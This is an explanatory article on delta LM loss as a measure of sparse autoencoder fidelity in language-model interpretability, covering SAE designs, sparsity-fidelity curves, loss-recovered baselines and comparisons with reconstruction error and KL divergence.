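# Downstream language-model loss as a measure of sparse autoencoder fidelity

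## What a sparse autoencoder does and why its effect on model loss is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites each vector of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as legal vocabulary or the number 5. The rewritten vector does not match the original exactly. To measure how much this matters, researchers replace the original vectors with the rewritten ones, let the language model finish its computation, and record how much worse it predicts text. This rise in prediction loss, called delta LM loss, is a standard test of how faithful an SAE is to the model.

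### Activations and where to read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position predicts the next token. Most are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that recurs in this literature, has 42 layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which passes through every layer. Each layer contains two blocks that read this vector and add to it. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each position separately. An activation is the vector for one token at one site, which can be the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream has 512 entries.

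The choice of site matters because earlier layers affect later ones only through the residual stream. An error there affects everything downstream, whereas a single attention or MLP output is usually a small addition to that stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes SAEs trained on all three sites.

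The individual entries of a model's activation vectors are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an MLP neuron in a one-layer model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. This works because only a few features are present at any one token. If this explanation is right, researchers should look for more directions than there are dimensions, with each activation using only a few of them.

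### The autoencoder

Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ entries. The SAE consists of an encoder $f$ and a decoder that produces the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is a list of $M$ non-negative numbers, most of them zero, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 units on a layer of 512 neurons. Each unit has a direction in activation space, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder sums the directions of the active units, weighted by their values. Lieberum and colleagues call these units latents and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself may represent. Older papers use "feature" for both.

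Training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, $S$, penalises the use of many latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. For a given method and dictionary size, a sparser code usually means a worse reconstruction, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out.

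The main designs differ in the activation function $\sigma$ and in the penalty. The original ReLU SAE sets negative encoder outputs to zero and adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, which pushes weak latents to zero. The TopK SAE, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), keeps the $K$ largest latents and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty. The Gated SAE, introduced in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), uses one part of the encoder to determine which latents are on and another to set their strength, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first part. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every latent below its own learned threshold and penalizes the number of active latents directly.

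The later designs all respond to shrinkage, a defect of the L1 penalty that makes an SAE's outputs too small. If a single latent with activation $f$ has to reproduce the value 1, and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$. This is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so the trained SAE returns half the true value, although $f = 1$ would reproduce it exactly. The example also shows why the training loss is a poor way to compare SAEs. It combines error with a penalty that differs between designs, so comparisons need separate measures of sparsity and fidelity.

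### L0, FVU and delta LM loss

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents per token, $\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50 uses, on average, about 0.3 per cent of its dictionary for each token.

Fidelity has two common measures. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

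$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that reconstructs activations no better than predicting their mean would. Some papers instead report $1-\text{FVU}$, the fraction of variance explained.

Delta LM loss depends on what the language model does next. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats and a probability of one tenth costs 2.30. Splicing means replacing the activation at one site with the SAE's reconstruction during the forward pass, while the later layers run as usual. Then

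$$\Delta = \text{CE}(\text{model with SAE spliced in}) - \text{CE}(\text{untouched model}),$$

with both terms computed on the same text.

In an early measurement, reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the residual stream activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with a reconstruction. The model's perplexity on the Pile, a large public text collection, rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so the delta LM loss was $\ln(40/25)$, or about 0.47 nats, which means the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of 1.6 on geometric average. This is a large increase in loss for one layer of a small model, and the researchers concluded that their dictionaries failed to capture all the information in the activations.

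### Equal errors, unequal damage

FVU is simpler and takes less compute, since it doesn't require a second run of the language model. But it is based on squared error, which weights all directions equally, while the rest of the model is far more sensitive to some directions than to others.

A toy calculation makes the point. Suppose the activation sits near a flat point of the loss, so that small moves change the loss only to second order. For a small error $e$ the rise in loss is then approximately

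$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvatures. Take two dimensions, with curvature 10 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, and consider an error of length 0.1 along each axis in turn. The squared error is 0.01 both times. Along the first axis the loss rises by $\tfrac12 \times 10 \times 0.01 = 0.05$; along the second it rises by $\tfrac12 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$. Squared-error training treats these two mistakes as interchangeable, although one does a hundred times the harm of the other. The two measures would rank SAEs identically in this setting only if the curvature were the same in every direction.

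The gradient of the loss is generally not zero at individual tokens, so the change in loss also includes a first-order term, the gradient times the error, which can be positive or negative. If the errors are unrelated to the gradient, this term averages out over many tokens and curvature determines the result, but a systematic error such as shrinkage may not average out. SAE errors are also not always small enough for the approximation to hold. Splicing the SAE's reconstruction into the model avoids these problems, because one extra run gives the actual change in loss without approximation. It also avoids computing the matrix of second derivatives $H$, which for Pythia-70M's residual stream would have 262,144 entries, different for every token.

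FVU can also make an SAE look more accurate than it is, because it pools the error from all directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few very large activation values put most of the variance along the first principal component. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that component unexplained. If the first principal component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost exactly, FVU understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$, which is roughly 890 for this model.

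The neglected part seems to matter to the model's predictions. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the SAE's input and added it back afterwards, error on the remainder fell by 33.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. By the same arithmetic, variance explained would have risen only from about 99.96 to 99.98 per cent. Yet across the models they tested, removing the direction cut the increase in loss from splicing by up to 44 per cent at the same sparsity. Gemma Scope's results hint at a similar mismatch between variance explained and loss, since FVU was about the same at all three sites but delta LM loss was consistently higher in the residual stream.

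Delta LM loss is also practical to measure because it needs only ordinary text, without labels or human raters. Other tests of an SAE take a lot of preparation. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled datasets to check whether latents matched concepts they expected to find. The Gated SAE team ran a double-blind study with expert raters. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each latent and GPT-3.5 predict the latent's activity from that description.

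More importantly, reconstruction error limits what an explanation can cover. If a researcher explains some behaviour of the model by listing the latents that produce it, the explanation omits whatever the reconstruction dropped, however clear the latents are. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with some error may have missed exactly the features most relevant to behaviour. Bricken and colleagues held that in a useful decomposition the latents should have interpretable causes, have interpretable effects, and account for a significant part of the layer's function, which they gauged by the loss. They added that their SAE training did not use effects on the model's output, so those effects could serve as a check on the result. The loss does not show whether the latents mean anything to a person.

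### How the measure became standard

In 2023 the test was still a secondary check. Cunningham and colleagues reported their perplexity figure under limitations and suggested that future SAEs might be trained to minimise the change in the model's output directly. A month later, Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge SAEs by, as test loss is used in ordinary machine learning, but found none satisfactory.

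The architecture papers of 2024 relied more on this test because they needed a way to show that one SAE was better than another. In April, the Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues formally defined L0 and loss recovered, a rescaled form of delta LM loss taken from Bricken and colleagues. Its main result, that Gated SAEs need about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity, is based on those two measures. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also warned that the two measures did not fully capture an SAE's quality. In June, Gao and colleagues reported the difference in cross-entropy, and in July the JumpReLU paper compared its own design with Gated and TopK SAEs by their fidelity at matched sparsity.

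Gemma Scope followed in August 2024 and called delta LM loss its "primary metric", with FVU second. It also states that there was no consensus on a reliable metric for the quality of an SAE or its latents. These statements are compatible because "primary" ranked delta LM loss first among measures of reconstruction fidelity, and the team evaluated more than fidelity.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the successor suite on 19 December 2025. It covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), no longer ranks delta LM loss above FVU, but doesn't explain why. It calls both "primary metrics" of fidelity and still plots them against L0. An automated scoring system assesses interpretability separately. The paper keeps the earlier sentence about the lack of consensus.

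One change in training does affect how to read the loss figures. McDougall and colleagues finetuned a selection of their SAEs end to end, which means that the training signal passed through the language model itself. The objective was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}.$$

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the spliced model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's. The factor $\alpha$, which is treated as a constant during training, scales the KL term to the size of the reconstruction error, so that $\beta$ alone sets their relative weight. Cunningham and colleagues had proposed something similar. Because these SAEs were trained partly to achieve a low delta LM loss, a low value is weaker independent confirmation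 than it was for Bricken and colleagues.

Researchers have continued to report downstream loss through 2026, under various names. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) proposed arranging latents in a hierarchy of parents and children. Alongside tests of the hierarchy, it still reported downstream loss and variance explained at four sparsity levels. Delisle and Tan call the downstream-loss measure "splice cost".

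*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The loss there is cross-entropy on the masked tokens, and the comparison is otherwise unchanged. In the early layers of Dream-7B, at low L0, delta LM loss was negative, meaning that the model predicted better with the SAE in place than without it. In ordinary language models the effect was absent or much weaker. A perfect reconstruction would give exactly zero, so these SAEs had altered the model's computation in a way that happened to help. The first-order term in the expansion above allows for this, so the SAE with the lowest delta LM loss is not always the most faithful one.

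## Measuring the rise in loss and plotting it against sparsity

A delta LM loss of 0.1 nats may be good for an SAE that uses 20 latents per token but poor for one that uses 500, because more active latents usually allow a better reconstruction. Researchers therefore train several SAEs that differ only in sparsity and plot each one's loss against its L0, which gives a sparsity-fidelity curve. Most papers that propose a new SAE design compare its curve with those of older designs.

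### Gemma Scope's procedure

Each curve is for one site and one dictionary width. Lieberum and colleagues used three sites in each layer: the attention heads' outputs, joined into one vector before the attention block's final linear map; the MLP output after its normalisation step; and the residual stream after the MLP output is added. Widths ranged from 16,384 to about a million latents.

For each site and width, the team trained SAEs at several values of the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$, a search that TopK SAEs don't need. Raw activations differ in size by orders of magnitude between sites, which would change the balance between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. So they divided the activations by a constant to make their mean squared length 1, which made settings transfer better between sites.

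The evaluation text came from the same distribution as the SAEs' training text and consisted of 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens in all. Some passages are much harder to predict than others, and running the untouched and spliced models on the same text cancels most of that variation when one loss is subtracted from the other.

Before averaging, the team masked the special tokens (padding and the markers for the start and end of a sequence), which the SAEs had not been trained on. Anyone repeating the measurement also has to decide whether to splice at the start marker. Later tokens can attend to it, so an error there can raise their loss even when the marker's own loss is masked.

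Sequence length is another setting to match. In Gemma Scope, squared error rose steeply over the first few tokens of a sequence. Delta LM loss was noisy but also seemed slightly lower on those tokens. Gao and colleagues used contexts of only 64 tokens, so early positions carry far more weight in their averages than they would with longer contexts.

Each SAE then becomes one point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and delta LM loss on the vertical. Points nearer the bottom left are better. To compare two designs, a reader looks at the heights of their curves at the same L0.

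L0 counts every active latent equally, including those that barely affect the prediction. To see how evenly the work was spread, Lieberum and colleagues estimated each active latent's influence on the score of the correct next token, using its activation and the gradient along its direction. They converted the sizes of these influences into shares $p$ that sum to 1, and computed

$$r = \frac{e^{S(p)}}{N},$$

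where $S(p)$ is the entropy of the shares and $N$ the number of active latents. The numerator is an effective number of latents. If four are active, and one has 97 per cent of the influence and the others 1 per cent each, the effective number is about 1.2 and $r$ is about 0.3. The team found that influence became more diffuse as L0 rose, most of all in the residual stream.

### Results by site, width and text

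Residual stream SAEs had the highest delta LM loss, and Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because the stream is the only path to later layers. Suppose, for illustration, that an MLP output is a tenth as long as the residual stream it joins, and that SAEs at both sites make errors 30 per cent as long as their inputs. The residual SAE then disturbs the stream by 30 per cent of its length, and the MLP SAE disturbs it by 3 per cent. If the loss rises with the square of the error, the residual SAE raises it a hundred times as much as the MLP SAE does.

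The same protocol works for transcoders, which replace the whole MLP by predicting its output from its input. On Gemma 2 2B, transcoders raised the loss more than MLP-output SAEs did at equal L0. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found the opposite, and the team could not tell whether model size, architecture or training details explained the difference.

Wider SAEs had lower loss at a given L0. The clearest evidence comes from a series of SAEs trained on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with widths doubling from 16,384 to about 524,000 latents. Lieberum and colleagues did not conclude that wider is always better. A latent in a narrow SAE often splits into several specialised latents in a wider one, and the sparsity penalty may lead wide SAEs to use latents for frequent combinations of features they already represent.

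The rise in loss also depended on the type of text. Across subsets of the Pile, the SAEs did best on DeepMind's mathematics problems, perhaps because these are so formulaic. They did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because they were trained mostly on English text. An average over one corpus can hide a large rise in loss on text the researcher cares about. Changing the language model did less harm. On responses written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the tuned model.

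Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE with 18,432 latents and an L0 of 64 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Inserting the SAE increased the model's loss by roughly 0.12 nats, from 2.476 to about 2.60.

Their main experiment shows that the rise in loss depends on the later layers as well as on the SAE. They froze trained Gemma Scope SAEs, added small trainable matrices to the layers after the splice, and trained these matrices on 15 million tokens to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original model's. The rise in loss shrank by 30 to 55 per cent, although the latents, the L0 and the reconstruction were unchanged. Information discarded by the SAE therefore cannot account for the whole of the original rise, and some of it seems to come from later layers handling slightly unfamiliar inputs badly.

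Some uses require several SAEs in the model at once, such as tracing how latents in one layer affect those in another. Memory can then become limited, so Lieberum and colleagues checked whether lower numerical precision would distort the results. They found a negligible difference between 32-bit arithmetic and bfloat16, a common 16-bit format.

A more serious obstacle is that the loss can rise sharply when several SAEs are spliced in at once. When Chen and colleagues spliced public SAEs with an L0 of 50 into Llama-3.1-8B, one SAE gave a loss of 2.60 nats, three gave 3.55, five gave 9.88, seven gave 7.83 and fifteen gave 11.00. A uniform guess over that model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.8. The loss was lower with seven SAEs than with five, so the choice of layers matters as well as their number. A small delta LM loss at one site therefore does not guarantee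 that a model with SAEs at many sites will still work.

### Raw loss, loss recovered and equivalent compute

Raw delta LM loss is easy to compute, but whether 0.1 nats is a lot depends on the model and the site. Loss recovered tries to supply a reference point by comparing the SAE with an ablation, which removes the activation's information altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

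Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the average activation over a dataset. At a fixed site with a fixed baseline, the denominator is the same for every SAE, so loss recovered ranks them exactly as raw delta LM loss does. Between sites the denominator changes, and the ranking can flip. The figures here are invented:

| Site | Original loss | Spliced loss | Zero-ablated loss | Delta LM loss | Loss recovered |
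|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 2.50 | 2.60 | 12.50 | 0.10 | 99% |
| MLP output | 2.50 | 2.51 | 2.60 | 0.01 | 90% |

The residual stream SAE raises the loss ten times as much as the MLP SAE but gets the better score. It scores higher because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, while the model still performs fairly well without one MLP.

Mean ablation does less damage, which makes the score stricter. If it raised the residual stream loss in this example to only 7.50, the same SAE would recover 98 per cent. Scores from different sites still aren't comparable, because mean-ablating the residual stream also does far more harm than mean-ablating a single block. The forum post *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* also scales its "performance hit" by the mean-ablated and original losses. It suggests fitting a Hill curve, a standard saturating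 function, to the points, because five or six curves close together are hard to compare by eye.

A third scale is equivalent pretraining compute. It asks how much compute would be needed to train an ordinary language model, with no SAE, to the same loss as the spliced one. Suppose loss falls with training compute $C$ as $L = aC^{-\alpha}$. A model whose loss has risen from $L$ to $L+\Delta$ then matches one trained with a fraction

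$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L}{L+\Delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

of the compute. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.05, the residual stream SAE in the table leaves the model at 46 per cent of its original compute and the MLP SAE at 92 per cent, which restores the order given by raw loss. The formula also shows why raw loss is hard to compare between models. The same rise of 0.10 nats in a stronger model, with an original loss of 1.50, would leave only 28 per cent.

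Gao and colleagues spliced OpenAI's largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, into the residual stream of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. The SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. If zeroing the stream raised the loss by ten nats, for instance, the missing 1.8 per cent would be 0.18 nats, and at GPT-4's level, reducing the loss by that much takes a great deal of training.

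The 10 per cent figure is easier to grasp, but it describes only average loss. A smaller model and GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstructions can have the same average loss and do badly on quite different tokens, so the figure doesn't mean that the SAE captured a tenth of what GPT-4 had learned.

In April 2024, Leo Gao asked why zero ablation should be the relevant baseline, in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum post announcing the Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. In his experiments, zero ablation drastically increased the loss. He guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90 per cent of GPT-4's loss by this standard while explaining only a tiny fraction of its abilities. He proposed the equivalent loss of compute as a more natural measure.

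Neel Nanda, one of two co-authors of the paper who replied, called the zero baseline "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. He thought the compute measure would be nice to have, but that it was hard to get the scaling laws precise enough. He also said the baseline didn't affect the paper's comparison of Gated and ordinary SAEs, because rescaling the scores preserves their order.

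Arthur Conmy said the team used zero ablation mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. It was also easier to explain, because a mean baseline requires stating where the mean comes from. He objected to compute equivalence because it is "really expensive to compute", since it requires facts about smaller language models as well as the SAE. He also thought it would transfer poorly between sites.

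Gao answered that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one and that many model series already include them. He argued that poor transfer between sites would affect any measure based on reconstruction, because different parts of a model hold information of different importance. Conmy then edited his comment to withdraw the point about transfer, since one could rescale compute in the same way as loss, but he did not withdraw the point about the compute that smaller models need.

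Nanda is right to worry about precision. In the invented example, changing $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.04 lowers the residual stream SAE's score from 46 to 38 per cent. A laboratory with a family of similarly trained models can fit the curve, but most outside researchers can't. The revised Gated SAE paper lists the raw losses, which Conmy said would let readers rescale them as they wished. Anyone with the original, spliced and ablated losses can calculate either version of loss recovered, and compute equivalence too if a scaling curve exists.

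### When a better curve hides a worse dictionary

On any of these scales, a useless SAE could in principle sit at the bottom left of the plot. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide autoencoder that activates one latent per token, with latents so dense in activation space that one always matches the input. It has an L0 of 1 and reconstructs perfectly, so its delta LM loss is zero. But it explains nothing, because it is a lookup table that gives each activation its own entry and doesn't reveal any parts that activations share.

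Nobody could build this SAE, since the number of latents needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. But ordinary increases in width have the same effect to a lesser degree. Choosing 50 active latents out of 16,384 conveys about 486 bits, not counting their strengths, and choosing 50 out of a million conveys about 786, yet both SAEs are plotted at an L0 of 50. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare reconstruction error across widths. At the other end of the axis, reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the activation.

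In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that researchers should not pick just any L0 between these extremes and accept the matching loss, because an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong latents. Suppose two features, each of strength 1 and at right angles, always occur together, and the SAE may use only one latent. A latent that represents the first feature correctly leaves a squared error of 1. Training on reconstruction error will instead favour a latent pointing halfway between the two features, because it leaves no error.

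Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic activations, where they knew the true features. Their smallest model had five features, with two active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. They then started an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on a component of the co-occurring feature. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative component instead.

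A larger model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some features but still learned many correctly, whereas with an L0 of 5 the mixing affected every latent. The trained SAE at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a correct SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, though their latents looked little like the true features. Choosing by the curve would therefore have meant rejecting the correct SAE.

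These plots use variance explained, and the synthetic data does not come from a language model, so the experiment does not test delta LM loss directly. Delta LM loss likely has the same weakness, though. Splicing passes only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ to the later layers, so two SAEs with identical reconstructions have identical delta LM loss, even if their latents are very different. If mixing features improves the reconstruction in directions the model uses, it will also lower the loss.

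The evidence from real models is less direct because nobody knows their true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They scored the SAEs on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier has to detect a concept from a few latents. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, but many public SAEs, including ones for large models, have an L0 below 100.

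They also devised a check that needs no labels. They project activations onto every latent's decoder direction, rank the projections by size, and take the value of one well down the ranking. For a clean dictionary this value should be near zero, because most latents are irrelevant to most tokens. In the synthetic model with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In the language models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, close to where probing performance peaked.

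The agreement between the two tests supports the claim that very sparse SAEs mix features. The L0 of 200 comes from particular layers of two small models, though, and even there it may not be right for every latent. At an L0 of 750 in Gemma 2 2B, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group had become large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others.

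## Comparing the rise in loss with reconstruction error and output divergence

If squared error predicted delta LM loss reliably, researchers could skip the extra run of the language model. For SAEs of one design, at one site and one sparsity, it comes close. Gao and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths on GPT-2 Small, with L0 fixed at 128, and found a clean power law between the two measures:

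$$\Delta \approx c \cdot \text{MSE}^{\gamma}.$$

Delta LM loss plotted against squared error on logarithmic axes is a rising straight line, so the SAE with the lower squared error has the lower delta LM loss. KL divergence also followed a power law.

The second-order approximation $\tfrac12 e^\top H e$ gives a reason to expect this. If a wider SAE makes errors in the same directions as a narrower one, but smaller, the loss falls in proportion to the squared error and $\gamma$ is 1. An exponent far from 1 would suggest that the directions change with width, or that the errors are too large for the approximation.

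The relation between squared error and delta LM loss differed between SAE designs. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs had a lower delta LM loss than SAEs with other activation functions, so comparing them by squared error alone would have understated the advantage of TopK.

The loss also failed to track squared error closely when Gao and colleagues took SAEs trained to keep $k$ latents and, after training, let them keep more. A few extra latents improved the reconstruction, but many extra ones made squared error substantially worse and had a smaller effect on the loss. Perhaps the extra latents changed the reconstruction mainly in directions that later layers hardly use.

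### Different sites, model sizes and training stages

FVU is a poor guide to how the rise in loss compares across sites, because it divides the reconstruction error by each site's own variance. At an FVU of 0.2, the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variance, whether the site is the whole residual stream or a small addition to it. This is why Gemma Scope's SAEs could have similar FVU at all three sites and still raise the loss most in the residual stream.

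Dividing by activation variance may also make the share of variance explained misleading when comparing different models. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, describes SAEs in the middle layers of models of different sizes. At fixed sparsity, the share of variance explained was inflated in larger models, while the spliced models preserved the original behaviour less well. The log attributes the inflation to how activation variance changes with model size.

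Papers do not all divide squared error by the same quantity. Wang and colleagues divide it by the mean squared length of the activations instead of their variance. If the mean activation accounts for 90 per cent of that squared length, an SAE that always outputs the mean would explain 90 per cent of the "variance" by their formula and none by $1-\text{FVU}$.

Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base Gemma 2 9B to the instruction-tuned chat model, and the two metrics disagreed in a more puzzling way. On 1,024 of the chat model's responses, delta LM loss showed the base SAEs to be almost as good as SAEs trained on the chat model. By FVU, they were still reasonable but further behind.

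The team hypothesizes that finetuning mostly reweights features the base model already had and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a base SAE would fail to reconstruct the new features, which would raise FVU but barely change the loss.

If that is right, a researcher who relied on the loss could miss features that matter greatly in particular situations. For example, a feature might mark a request as dangerous and affect only one token in a thousand, the first word of a refusal. If dropping the feature raises the loss at that token by 3 nats, average loss rises by only 0.003 nats. The SAE would score almost perfectly on this measure even though it would be useless for studying refusals.

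The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. The chat SAEs were also an imperfect standard. They were trained on ordinary pretraining documents with chat markers added around them, so they may have lacked some chat-specific features. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues instead finetuned the base SAEs on the chat models' responses to real user prompts.

Delta LM loss does reflect some effects of instruction tuning. In the diffusion model Dream-7B, Wang and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base model and SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model behaved almost identically in five of the six layers they tested. In layer 27, the deepest of the six, the base model's SAE raised the loss on instruction responses much more than the instruction-tuned model's SAE did, so the features that tuning had changed there evidently mattered to prediction.

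### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

Squared error treats all directions alike, so a natural test is to compare an SAE's error with a random error of the same length. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, did this for GPT-2 Small on 2 million tokens. Each activation was replaced either by its SAE reconstruction or by a random point at the same distance from the original. Gurnee then measured the KL divergence between the original model's next-token distribution $P$ and the altered model's distribution $Q$:

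$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. The gap in cross-entropy was similar. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. The first was shrinkage, the tendency of SAE reconstructions to be shorter than the original activations, but scaling the original activations down to the length of the reconstructions produced almost no divergence. The second was that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens might reinforce one another, whereas random errors would not, but the gap remained when Gurnee altered only a single token.

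When the error $e$ is small, KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 e^\top F e$ for some curvature matrix $F$. There is no first-order term because KL divergence is zero when there is no error and can never be negative. For an error in a random direction, the expected KL divergence depends on the average curvature. A ratio of 4.5 therefore means that the SAE's errors lie in directions 4.5 times as sensitive as the average.

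That result might reflect the choice of random vectors more than the SAE, as Gurnee acknowledged. Suppose activations occupy only $m$ of the $n$ dimensions, and the rest don't affect the model's output. Most of a random error's length then lies in dimensions that have no effect, while an SAE error stays within the $m$ that do. If the model is equally sensitive to all $m$, the ratio is $n/m$. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so ratios of 2.2 and 4.5 would require activations to occupy about 350 and 170 of them.

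A commenter on the post suggested that the gap might even be a good sign. Later layers respond to activations along particular feature directions and may filter out small disturbances in other directions. If an SAE found those feature directions but got the strengths slightly wrong, its errors would be concentrated in the directions that do harm. Gurnee liked the argument but thought it implied that nearly every reconstruction would be unusually harmful. In a sample of individual tokens, however, many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random vector, and others did far more.

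Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the explanation from ignored dimensions with more realistic random errors. The direction of each error was the difference between two activations from unrelated text, or between two artificial vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Neither difference involved the activation being tested. An earlier baseline had moved that activation towards another one, which partly subtracts the original and so does extra damage.

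Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap with ordinary random vectors. With realistic random vectors, the KL divergence came much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions, and in layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs at several values of L0. The match varied considerably between layers, and they could not explain why.

Their result removes most of the reason to call SAE errors pathological, but it does not show that squared error is a good measure of fidelity. Two random displacements of the same length, and therefore the same squared error, had very different effects on the model depending on whether they followed the directions in which activations normally vary. The comparison is also a weak test of the SAE, because it shows only that the SAE's errors in layer 6 were about as harmful as a step of equal length in a typical activation direction.

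### Which part of the error raises the loss

An SAE's error can also be divided by whether it is predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the activation $x$. They called the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. Across their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the map accounted for between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error.

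Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error separately. The one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well and had less interpretable latents. They infer that nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn.

One experiment added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction before splicing it into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each part reduced the rise in loss roughly in proportion to its size, with linear error perhaps counting for slightly more. This suggests that nonlinear error is not harmless noise, since restoring harmless noise would not have changed the loss.

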